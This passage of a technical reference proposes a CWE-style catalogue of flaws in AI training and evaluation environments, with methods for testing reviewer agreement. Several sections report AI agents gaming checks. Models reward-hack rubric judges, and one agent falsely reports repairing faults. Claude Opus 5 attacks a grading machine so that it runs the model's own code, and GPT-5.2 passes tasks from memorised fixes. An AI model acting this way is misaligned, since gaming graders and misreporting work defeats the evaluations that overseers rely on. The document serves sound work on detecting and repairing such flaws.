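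A catalogue of environment flaws could discourage "weak", "broken" and "hackable" for the same reason as "insecure", and "leak" because it has several meanings. Another MITRE rule worth copying is that a name should describe the weakness without mentioning the attack or its consequences. "Tests writable by the agent" follows this rule, but "test tampering" breaks it by naming the attack.

### A template for an environment flaw

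The template below applies these ideas to one entry. The format and wording are proposals, and the two cases come from Thaman and *Avalon-M1*.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Reference answer readable by the agent |
| Definition | The environment stores the answer, or a decisive part of it, where the agent can read it with its normal access |
| Usage | Allowed |
| Evidence required | The location of the answer, and a log or test showing that the agent can read it |
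| Not enough evidence | A correct result with no visible work |
| Neighbour: "published solution reachable online" | Choose this if the agent got the answer from outside the environment |
| Neighbour: "file permissions can be bypassed" | Choose this if the agent needed another flaw to reach the answer |
| Neighbour: "grader accepts a result without evidence of the work" | Add this with an "also requires" link if the task required the work itself |
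| If the evidence is thin | List the candidates as "possibly instead" and leave the flaw unresolved |
| Example that fits | The agent finds the grader's index in a directory it can open |
| Example that does not fit | The agent downloads the official fix from GitHub |
| Status | Draft; nobody has tested agreement on this entry |

The neighbour fields matter most, because a definition that seems clear on its own may not help a reviewer choose between two similar entries. Each field gives a fact the reviewer can look up or test.

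Many people would search for this flaw under "leakage". CWE handles familiar terms by listing them as alternate terms. For example, "XXE" leads to CWE-611, whose full name is much longer. An environment catalogue could make "leakage" a search term for several entries without giving it a number that reviewers could use as a label.

### Whether the guidance helps

The best available evidence is the trend in discouraged labels. MITRE counted the labels on the 25 top-ranked weaknesses by usage:

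| Usage label | 2024 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 16,298 (82.33%) | 22,438 (79.19%) |
| Allowed-with-Review | 1,481 (7.48%) | 4,363 (15.40%) |
| Discouraged | 2,017 (10.19%) | 1,535 (5.42%) |

The number of discouraged labels fell by about a quarter while the total rose by 43%. In earlier lists, 10% or 11% of labels were discouraged, so the drop is unusual. MITRE calls it a marked improvement in labelling.

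MITRE's new counting method explains part of the drop. The table also omits every entry below 25th place. CWE-269, for example, fell below 25th place in 2025, so the table no longer includes its 219 discouraged labels.

Some of the remaining improvement may have come from direct correction. Before calculating the 2025 list, MITRE asked CNAs to review doubtful labels and removed many redundant parent labels itself. Written notes may have contributed less. CWE-20's change history first mentions its mapping notes in June 2023, but the discouraged share in the 2024 list was still in the usual range, and CWE-20 was still in the Top 25 in 2025.

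The figures also measure whether labellers chose a permitted entry, not whether they chose the right one. The Vim record in which an out-of-bounds read was labelled as an out-of-bounds write would count as Allowed. Guidance and correction together probably made CWE labels more specific, but the trend does not show that the labels became more accurate.

Compilers of a new catalogue could test their guidance by giving half the reviewers only names and definitions and the other half the full template, then asking both groups to label the same flaws. If builders had already confirmed each flaw by repairing it, the test would measure accuracy as well as agreement.

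### A test procedure

Compilers should also test agreement before they publish any counts. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose flaw instances from several developers, with extra cases for entries that look easy to confuse. Include some with thin evidence and some environments with no known flaw.
2. Give every reviewer the same evidence, such as the task, the grader's code and one transcript.
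3. Have at least two reviewers label each instance without discussing it. They should record the evidence they relied on and the entry they nearly chose.
4. Compare the labels and find out why the reviewers disagreed.
5. Revise the definitions and neighbour fields, and give the catalogue a new version number.
6. Repeat the test on fresh instances, preferably with someone who did not help write the rules.

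The last step matters because reviewers who have discussed a set of cases will agree on those cases even if the written rules are still unclear.

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure for a catalogue of what AI agents do while they work. The catalogue divides 10 actions, such as planning and retrieval, into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. Two members of the team used 30 descriptions to find and clarify ambiguous definitions. Then, without changing the definitions further, they independently labelled 20 descriptions they had not seen. Their kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions.

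These are good results, but both labellers were on the team that built the catalogue, so outsiders might agree less. With only 20 descriptions, one different label changes the observed agreement by five percentage points. The test also didn't cover the 120 narrowest categories.

The evidence reviewers receive in the second step can determine what they find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two model judges look for reward hacking. In one type of task, both judges identified reward hacking in 41 runs. In all 41, the evidence was in the record of the agent's actions and was not directly visible in its code. A reviewer who received only the code would probably have missed these cases, and a disagreement between that reviewer and someone who had the full record could not be used to judge the definitions.

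For the fourth step, MITRE has a vocabulary that compilers could adapt. Loveless (2008), in *CWE Mapping Analysis*, compared 573 items from two commercial code-analysis tools and a secure-programming guide with CWE 1.0, and sorted the results by how well an entry fitted. Five of the ten categories suggest different remedies:

| Loveless's category | Meaning | Remedy for an environment catalogue |
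|---|---|---|
| Bad entry | A suitable entry exists, but its wording is vague or inconsistent | Rewrite the entry |
| Missing | No entry covers the problem | Add an entry |
| Abstraction | The entry is broader or narrower than the problem | Use the parent, or consider a new child |
| Perspective | Several entries are defensible | Add an overlap link and a rule for choosing |
| Needs details | The description does not contain enough information | Get more evidence and leave the entry alone |

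The remedies are inferences, except for rewriting and adding entries, which Loveless also discusses. Perspective caused the most discussion and changes of mind. For example, a program that unlocks the same resource twice could fit an entry on releasing resources, one on locking them or one on duplicate operations. Tool makers sometimes used two entries for what they saw as one issue, and Loveless often took this as a sign that CWE needed a more specific entry.

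The test would take a lot of work. The CWE CVE Benchmark, a community project to build a standard test for labelling tools, requires at least five examples of each weakness where they exist. For 30 environment flaws, that would be 150 examples per round. People in the audit by Nong and colleagues took a median of 4.2 minutes per example. At that rate, each reviewer would need 10.5 hours per round, and reading a grader's code would probably take longer. Two rounds would use 300 examples, almost as many as the 331 hackable environments in *Terminal Wrench*. The catalogue's compilers may therefore have to begin with the entries that reviewers are most likely to confuse.

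### Cohen's kappa at two levels

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If 90% of flaws belong to one entry, two reviewers who label everything with that entry will agree every time without examining anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of instances on which the reviewers chose the same label. p_e is the sum, over all entries, of the share of labels one reviewer gave to the entry times the share the other reviewer gave to it. If each reviewer splits their labels evenly between two entries, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

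Suppose that two reviewers label 100 environment flaws at the base level. They agree on 70, and chance would produce agreement on 20:

κ = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625

In 15 of the 30 disagreements, the two base entries belong to the same class. If the compilers replace every base label with its class, the reviewers agree on 85 flaws. Chance agreement also rises, say to 40, because there are fewer classes than base entries:

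κ = (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75

The higher kappa does not prove that the coarser scheme is better, because the reviewers made no new decisions between the two calculations. Merging categories can never reduce the observed agreement, since any two labels that matched before will still match. But merging can raise or lower kappa, as Warrens (2010) showed in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, so compilers could improve their score by choosing which entries to merge.

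The two figures also measure different things. Even if labellers agree on "grader checks only part of the specification", a builder cannot tell from that label whether to add a test or a marking criterion. If the catalogue had only one entry, labellers would always agree, but their labels would carry no information. Kappa would be undefined, because p_e would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

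In this example, the results support using class totals in statistics while reviewers continue to record base entries. The compilers should look at the 15 disagreements within a class to see which definitions need work. The other 15 are more serious because they also affect the class totals.

A single kappa can also hide a problem with one entry. Warrens (2014) recommends separate figures for each category when there are three or more. Each figure comes from treating the entry as a yes-or-no question and comparing the reviewers' answers. The figures for rare entries will be unreliable. Even the overall kappa of 0.625 is fairly imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.51 to 0.74 for 100 instances.

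### Flaws with several labels

The usual kappa formula assumes one label per instance. In a catalogue with a primary label and typed links, compilers can calculate kappa from the primary labels alone. They can then use a yes-or-no comparison for each entry to check whether the reviewers recorded the same additional flaws.

For the checksum task, one reviewer might choose the readable answer as the primary label and "grader accepts a result without evidence of the work" as the secondary one, while another might reverse the two. Both reviewers found the same flaws, so the compilers should clarify the rule for choosing a primary label and leave the two definitions unchanged.

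The CWE CVE Benchmark requires partial credit for related labels. One candidate formula is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the number of steps between two entries in CWE's hierarchy. An exact match scores 1, a parent or child 0.5, and a sibling about 0.33.

The project combines these scores by comparing each suggested label with every correct label and taking the average, so even a perfect answer can lose marks. In its example, the correct labels are CWE-79 and CWE-89, which are three steps apart. A tool that returned exactly those two would score (1.00 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 for each label. Comparing each label only with its closest match would solve this. The project's own review makes other criticisms, including that the formula treats every step in the hierarchy as equally large.

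Partial credit also lumps together mismatches that the catalogue's compilers need to tell apart. A parent and its child are compatible labels, but two siblings may lead to different repairs. For environment flaws, reporting exact matches, compatible pairs and contradictions separately would be clearer.

### Language models as labellers

To help prepare the 2025 Top 25, MITRE ran a language-model tool on all 9,468 records selected for review. According to MITRE, the tool, developed by Chris Madden of Yahoo!, had access to the whole CWE list and had learned from sets of accurate labels. It suggested more specific entries, which the CNAs could accept or reject. In some cases it appeared to find technical details in linked documents that an analyst would probably have missed.

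MITRE considers the suggestions a good starting point but reports no accuracy or acceptance rate. People may accept a suggestion too readily if they see it before making up their own minds. Reviewers in an agreement test should therefore label each flaw before they see a model's suggestion.

The training labels are another risk. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) reports that NVD labels use CWE-20 as a catch-all. A test based on the same labels would reward a model for using CWE-20 the same way. The paper instead used AI-refined labels for about 290,000 samples, and its small model reached 87.4% accuracy. However, the test set was filtered for agreement, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

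*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) uses a safer rule for a related problem, labelling vulnerabilities with the techniques that attackers might use. It measures a model's agreement with expert labels before using the model to label more cases, and it keeps the expert labels separate from automatically derived ones. It warns against deriving labels by following existing links from CWE through a catalogue of attack patterns, because those links produce many spurious matches. Compilers of an environment catalogue could face the same problem if they converted exploit labels into flaw labels this way.

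A model can agree with a person on most cases and still get the totals wrong. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's labels with a human annotator's on a sample of 150 reward hacks. The labels recorded how openly the hacking model's reasoning treated the hack. The two agreed on 87.3%, with a kappa of 0.699, which implies about 58% agreement by chance. But GPT-5.5 judged 35.4% of the full set of 491 hacks deceptive, while the annotator judged 24.0% of the sample deceptive. Because the sample was random, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

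Models can also disagree about what counts as suspicious or exploitative. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), OpenAI's Astra applied these labels to many more attempts than other model judges did. The judges agreed more about which attempts were the most suspicious than about which category each belonged in. This suggests using models to choose which attempts people review first. *Incident-Arena* cautions that these results don't show which judge is more accurate.

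A model that labels environment flaws should quote its evidence, give a confidence score and name the alternatives it rejected. The CWE CVE Benchmark recommends all three for tools that assign CWE labels. Gao and colleagues also gave their models a library of ambiguous cases, with the labels people had chosen and the rules behind those choices. The catalogue's compilers could build a similar library from cases where people disagreed in their own labelling tests.

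People should then check the cases in which:

- the model reports low confidence or has little evidence;
- two models from different developers choose different entries;
- the label is a Discouraged entry, or a new one with few examples;
- the candidates are a pair that reviewers have often confused;
- the result would lead a builder to retire an environment or change an important grader.

They should also check a random sample of the remaining labels, because two models can make the same mistake with high confidence. If 100 random checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

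### Changing entries without breaking old records

Testing will lead to changes in the entries, and old labels must still make sense afterwards. MITRE's rules for CWE suggest a minimum for a new catalogue:

- **Permanent identifiers.** An entry keeps its number for life, and nobody reuses the number after the entry is retired.
- **Deprecation notes.** A retired entry stays in the catalogue with the reason and any replacement.
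- **Recorded versions.** The history of each entry gives the date and catalogue version of every change, along with any earlier names. Each flaw record should also state which version the reviewer used.

Deprecation notes are most useful for duplicates. According to CERT CVE's *CWE-423*, a page on a Croatian vulnerability site, this entry duplicated CWE-441 and all its content has moved there, so a program can safely replace the old number with the new one. CWE-377, "Insecure Temporary File", covered several different mistakes, so someone would have to re-examine each record using the original evidence instead of having a program replace the number.

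MITRE allows an entry's meaning to change under the same number but asks editors, in its format documentation, to mark such a change as "critical". For environment flaws, it would be safer to assign a new number whenever a change could make an old label wrong. An entry could keep its number if the change only clarifies the explanation or adds an example.

The October 2026 release of CWE shows how to change a catalogue's format without disrupting its users. MITRE published a draft of the new format with sample data on 3 September. On 28 October it released CWE 5.0 alongside version 4.21, which organisations can use while they update programs written for the old format.

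This arrangement requires MITRE to maintain two editions. The version numbers might also lead people to assume that 4.21 is months older than 5.0, although MITRE released them on the same day as parallel updates. An environment catalogue could avoid this confusion by giving the content and the file format separate version numbers. A flaw record would then need only the content version, because changing the format does not change what a label means.

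A parallel edition does not help users find changes in meaning. MITRE counts 1,179 entries with "major" changes in version 5.0, which is too many for most users to review. Many of those changes probably reflect the new format. A short list of entries whose meaning has changed would be more useful to reviewers, who could search their old records for those entry numbers and relabel only the affected flaws.

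## A worked catalogue of documented environment flaws

The catalogue below applies the scheme to ten flaws from sources published in 2026. It is an illustration for this reference, and nobody has adopted it or tested whether reviewers would agree on its labels. Eight of the flaws fit the first set of definitions, and the two that do not lead to changes.

### Five top-level mistakes and twelve base entries

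| Top-level mistake | Definition | Base entries |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion too loose | Work can meet the grader's criterion and still fail the task | Test suite does not exercise a required behaviour; marking scheme omits a required criterion; grader accepts a result without evidence of the work |
| Criterion too strict | Work can do the task and still fail the criterion | Test requires an unstated implementation detail; test requires an unstated behaviour |
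| Criterion misapplied | The grader does not follow its own criterion | Judge credits a criterion that the work does not meet; judge rewards a feature outside the criteria |
| Exposed answer or grader | The environment lets the agent read the answer or change the grader | Reference answer readable by the agent; grader writable by the agent |
| Faulty task or simulator | The agent cannot do the task from what it has, or the environment responds wrongly to its actions | Task omits information the agent needs; simulator gives a wrong result for a valid action; learned simulator lacks data on situations it must predict |

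The ladder for incomplete tests began with "grader accepts work that does not meet the specification". A lenient judge or an overwritten score can produce the same outcome, so that entry is too broad for a catalogue that covers all these flaws. This catalogue starts one step lower, with the incomplete criterion. It lists loose and strict criteria separately because a builder fixes a loose criterion by requiring more and a strict one by requiring less.

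A reviewer can tell a bad criterion from a misapplied one by imagining a grader that follows the written criterion exactly. If the score would still be wrong, the criterion is at fault. An exposed answer is a separate flaw, because the criterion may be sound and the grader may correctly accept a right answer that the agent copied. With a faulty simulator, the grader correctly scores what it finds, but the environment has spoiled the agent's work.

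Dharna and colleagues sort some borderline cases by what the designers changed. In early StarCraft II experiments, agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's own AI then took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues class this as a weakness of the environment because the designers stopped the hand-over, and say it would have been a reward flaw if the designers had instead penalized leaving the area. This rule is easy to apply, but a case can't be labelled until somebody has chosen a repair. This catalogue would put the case under the faulty simulator, because the mistake was the hand-over of control whichever repair was chosen.

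A few entries, such as "grader accepts a result without evidence of the work", have no case among the ten but have support elsewhere. In *Incident-Arena*, agents repair faults in running software systems. The team altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. A grader that read only the report would have accepted all 11, but checks on the running system rejected them.

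### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, but those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

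In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One task is to change pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, so that it reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer created. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error. The description, the test and the error message together are strong evidence for the label "test requires an unstated implementation detail".

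In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two. The label for this flaw is "test requires an unstated behaviour".

A reviewer could reasonably blame the description in both cases and choose "task omits information the agent needs". The catalogue puts every mismatch between tests and description under the strict criterion, because a reviewer finds it by comparing the two, whichever one the builder then changes. For pyreverse, the best repair is to loosen the test, because users of the program don't care what the function is called. For SymPy, the builder could either describe all three problems or remove the extra tests.

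OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which itself later needed a large clean-up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark "Flawed", which is a useful warning but doesn't help anyone repair a task.

### A weak judge and a one-sided rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judging model marked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The team wanted to separate the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric.

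To find the judge's mistakes, a panel of three stronger models marked the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular checkpoints, 25 training steps apart, the team looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The panel also consists of models, so it could have missed mistakes they all share. The label for this flaw is "judge credits a criterion that the work does not meet". Using a stronger judge has been tested as a repair, but it only partly fixes the flaw.

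The team also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the right one. These could become three narrower entries. Their shares were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, so separate counts would add little at present. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria might be an easy fix for the first kind of mistake, though the study did not test it.

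To find the rubric's mistakes, the team had strong models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the models using the rubric favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they favoured the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

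About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. This imbalance would explain the result, but the evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a model with a more balanced rubric. A perfect judge would not have helped, so the case belongs in its own record, under "marking scheme omits a required criterion".

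The distinction also helps in judging proposed repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all answers to the same prompt on the rest. This makes it harder for a model to earn reward with a fixed template. However, the method cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks, so it is unlikely to be enough for a rubric that hardly penalises errors.

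### A judge with a known bias

In most published cases, somebody has to infer the flaw from the results. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they create the flaw themselves. They take an ordinary judge's score and add a bonus for an irrelevant feature:

biased score = ordinary score + α × b

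Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main experiments). The four features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The team trained a small model with each bonus on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

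All eight combinations have the same flaw, "judge rewards a feature outside the criteria". A list of exploits would include only the six in which the model found the bonus, although a longer run or a more capable model might have found it in the other two. The flaw is artificial, and real judges have overlapping biases that a single bonus does not reproduce. But the cause is certain, so the catalogue's compilers could use environments like these to measure how often reviewers choose the correct label.

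### Two simulator cases

RoboTwin is a benchmark for robot control models. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot places a can in a basket and lets go, and the can sometimes flies out at several metres per second. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) traces this to PhysX, the program that simulates the physics. Because of a fixed threshold in its collision detection, PhysX calculates that the can is about two centimetres inside the basket's thin wall, even though the two are not touching. It then removes the supposed overlap in a single step, which throws the can out.

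The team ran the control model LingBot-VA on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and an object flew out in 40 of its 44 failures. The evidence for the cause is unusually good because the team could replay a recorded run exactly, changing only one setting. With the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, up from 89, and no objects flew out.

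Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates objects also stops them from flying out, but it is a worse fix. On another basket task, LingBot-VA succeeded in 87.5% of the original runs and 50% of new runs with the limit on, which suggests that the limit interferes with something the task needs.

The label for this flaw is "simulator gives a wrong result for a valid action", because the success check was right that the can was outside the basket. A reviewer might instead label it a grading flaw, since correct work received no credit. RoboTwin already had evidence of the problem, because it runs a scripted demonstration from each starting position and skips the positions where the demonstration fails. On the can task it skipped 22 positions, and in 16 of those the same fault had occurred during the demonstration.

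The second case is harder to diagnose. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a robot will move, and a control policy can train on its predictions. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator's developers had released a 200-second recording of the robot walking, in which it never falls. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still in a separate physics model.

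The missing falls are an obvious possible cause, because a network cannot learn to predict falls from data that contains none. However, the main training set also had only about 0.13% as many steps as the original developers reported using. Better predictions did not guarantee walking either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the developers' own simulator, and all of them predicted more accurately than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 produced failing policies. Singh also tested the policies in a self-built physics model, not on a real robot. The evidence supports the top-level label "faulty task or simulator", with "learned simulator lacks data on situations it must predict" as a possible narrower one.

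Singh also found that the recording joins ten separate episodes without marking where each begins, so 3.5% of the training samples combined the end of one episode with the start of the next. In 32 comparisons, these samples never made a simulator measurably worse. The defect still belongs in the catalogue, but a builder with limited time should fix other problems first.

### A flaw that fits two branches

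Some exposed answers are easy to label, such as the readable index in Thaman's log-search task. A restriction solved that case, and applying similar restrictions across the whole benchmark cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (88% in relative terms) without lowering the rate of correct answers.

An incident during the development of *Incident-Arena* is harder to label. In an early version of some tasks, Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that ran the grader, making it execute code the model had written, instead of completing the task. The paper attributes this to poor construction of the environment, because the team had left out required submission criteria. The published evidence is a short description by the environment's builders, without a transcript.

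Under the original definitions, the paper's explanation puts the flaw under "task omits information the agent needs", in the branch for faulty tasks. The agent's behavior suggests "grader writable by the agent", in the branch for exposed graders. That entry doesn't quite fit, because the agent did not edit the grader's files. It sent data that the other machine automatically ran as code. CWE lists the underlying software mistake as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", but neither definition in this catalogue mentions anything like it.

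It helps to consider each repair separately. If the builder added the submission criteria, most agents would probably submit their work normally, but the grading machine would still be open to any agent that tried to attack it. If the builder secured the grading machine, the attack would fail, but honest agents would still not know what to submit. The omission may have given the agent a reason to attack, while the unsafe handling of data made the attack possible. Two changes to the definitions follow from this:

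- "Grader writable by the agent" becomes **"agent can control the grader"**. The agent can alter the grader's code, tests or scores, or make its machine run code. Reviewers should use this label whenever that has happened, whatever prompted the agent to try.
- **"Task omits information the agent needs"** now applies as a primary label only if an honest agent could not complete or submit the work. If the omission only made an exploit more likely, reviewers should add the entry with an "also requires" link.

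The primary label is now "agent can control the grader", with an "also requires" link to the missing information. The link is loose, because another agent might have attacked the machine even with complete instructions. If someone showed that honest agents could not submit their work, the missing information would need its own record.

In the released version of *Incident-Arena*, the agent's machine can reach only approved addresses and has no access to the grader's secrets. The paper does not say which change fixed this flaw. On every task, the team also ran a reference solution, which passed, and an agent that does nothing, which failed. These checks would probably have missed both mistakes, because the reference solution is a script written by people who know how to submit, and neither run attacks the grader. The team's other check, in which agents try to cheat, had a better chance of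 finding the exposed machine.

### A flaw that fits no branch

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the team considered almost impossible. One was a change to the web framework Django. The tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the name apparently came from its training data.

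OpenAI then had another model question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce exact details of some official fixes. Given a short hint about a different Django task, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and the condition the fix added.

None of the five top-level mistakes covers the remembered solution:

- **Criterion too loose:** the model's code did what the task asked.
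- **Criterion too strict:** the unstated parameter is a flaw of this kind, but it explains why other models failed and not why this one passed.
- **Criterion misapplied:** the tests ran as their authors intended.
- **Exposed answer or grader:** the environment did not show the model anything it should not have seen.
- **Faulty task or simulator:** the task works, and nothing interfered with the model's actions.

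OpenAI put 5.1% of the audited tasks, or about seven, under "other" because they did not fit its own categories. Doing the same here would be easy and would avoid forcing flaws into the wrong entries, but an "other" entry does not identify anything a builder can repair.

The difficulty is that the definition of an exposed answer assumes the environment exposed it. Here the builder's mistake was to choose a task whose solution was public before the model's training ended. The top-level entry is now defined as "the agent can get the answer, or control the grader, without doing the work, whether through the environment or from earlier training". A new base entry, "task solution in the model's training data", is listed under it.

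The new entry is better placed beside "reference answer readable by the agent" than under faulty tasks, though it could also go there, since the builder chose the wrong task. Reviewers will sometimes confuse a remembered answer with a copied one, and if the two entries share a parent, that mistake won't change the top-level totals.

After the revision, the new entry is the Django case's primary label. An "also requires" link connects the case to "test requires an unstated implementation detail", because knowing the parameter's name helps only if the tests require it. To repair the flaw, OpenAI proposes using privately written tasks and testing models for remembered solutions.

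The new entry has to name the model and the date its training data ends, because the same task could be sound for a model whose training ended before Django published the fix. The other entries can mostly describe the environment alone. Neither revision makes an earlier label wrong, so the existing entries could keep their numbers under the rules for changing entries.

### The ten records

| Case | Primary label | Linked entry | Level | Repair |
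|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyreverse function name | Test requires an unstated implementation detail | None | Base | Test the behaviour instead of the name; proposed |
| SymPy's three problems | Test requires an unstated behaviour | None | Base | Describe all three or remove the extra tests; proposed |
| Weak judge | Judge credits a criterion that the work does not meet | None | Base | Use a stronger judge; tested, works partly |
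| One-sided rubric | Marking scheme omits a required criterion | None | Base | Add criteria that penalise errors and padding; proposed |
| CHERRL bonus | Judge rewards a feature outside the criteria | None | Base | Remove the bonus; tested in comparison runs |
| Log index | Reference answer readable by the agent | None | Base | Remove the index from the agent's reach; tested |
| Flying can | Simulator gives a wrong result for a valid action | None | Base | Use the smaller threshold; tested |
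| Walking simulator | Faulty task or simulator | Possibly instead: learned simulator lacks data on situations it must predict | Top | Record falls as well as walking; proposed |
| Grading machine | Agent can control the grader | Also requires: task omits information the agent needs | Base | Isolate the grader and state how to submit; effect not reported |
| Remembered Django fix | Task solution in the model's training data | Also requires: test requires an unstated implementation detail | Base | Use private tasks; proposed |

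The totals below leave out the uncertain label for the walking simulator:

| Top-level mistake | Primary labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion too loose | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion too strict | 2 | 3 |
| Criterion misapplied | 2 | 2 |
| Exposed answer or grader | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty task or simulator | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 12 |

Exposed answers and graders are the largest group by primary label, but they tie for first with two other groups when all labels are counted. Neither result shows which flaws are common, because the catalogue includes these cases to test the boundaries between entries, and the unit of counting is arbitrary. For example, OpenAI's audit contributes one record for each of two kinds of strict test. If every task in those two categories had its own record, strict criteria would have about 75 primary labels instead of two.

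To estimate how common a flaw is, researchers have to check every task in a defined collection. Bercovich and colleagues checked every task in their five source benchmarks for exploits and confirmed that 13% to 24% of the tasks in each were hackable.

The sample is also too small and too selective to show which flaws do the most damage or whether any are becoming rarer. Researchers tend to publish flaws they have managed to diagnose, so subtle ones are probably missing. Several cases come from benchmarks, and none comes from the private environments in which large developers train their main models. Nobody has labelled the ten cases independently, so they provide no evidence that different labellers would agree. All ten cases now fit the definitions, but the definitions were changed to accommodate two of them, so an eleventh case might not fit.

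### The same cases for builders and reviewers

A builder who is working on one part of an environment could use this arrangement:

| Part of the environment | Cases to look at |
|---|---|
| Task description | Pyreverse function name, SymPy's three problems, grading machine |
| Tests | Pyreverse function name, SymPy's three problems, remembered Django fix |
| Judge and rubric | Weak judge, one-sided rubric, CHERRL bonus |
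| Files, permissions and machines | Log index, grading machine |
| Simulator | Flying can, walking simulator |
| Source of the tasks | Remembered Django fix |

Several cases appear twice, so the rows add up to 14 and suit browsing but not counting. Reviewers could use a list of checks instead:

| Check | What the reviewer needs | Cases it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tests with the description | The task's files | Pyreverse function name, SymPy's three problems |
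| Mark answers again with stronger judges, with and without the rubric | Answers from before and after training | Weak judge, one-sided rubric |
| Compare answers from early and late in training | Training logs | CHERRL bonus |
| List everything the agent can read, change or contact | The running environment | Log index, grading machine |
| Run a solution known to be correct | The running environment | Flying can |
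| Test the trained policy elsewhere | A second simulator or a real robot | Walking simulator |
| Ask the model to recall the solution | Access to the model | Remembered Django fix |

A reviewer who has the right evidence can still miss a flaw by using the wrong check. In the CHERRL experiments, monitors that read the model's answers one step at a time missed the hacking in three of six runs, while an agent that compared answers from different stages of training found it in all six. A reviewer with only the task's files could do little beyond the first check and would probably find two of the ten flaws.
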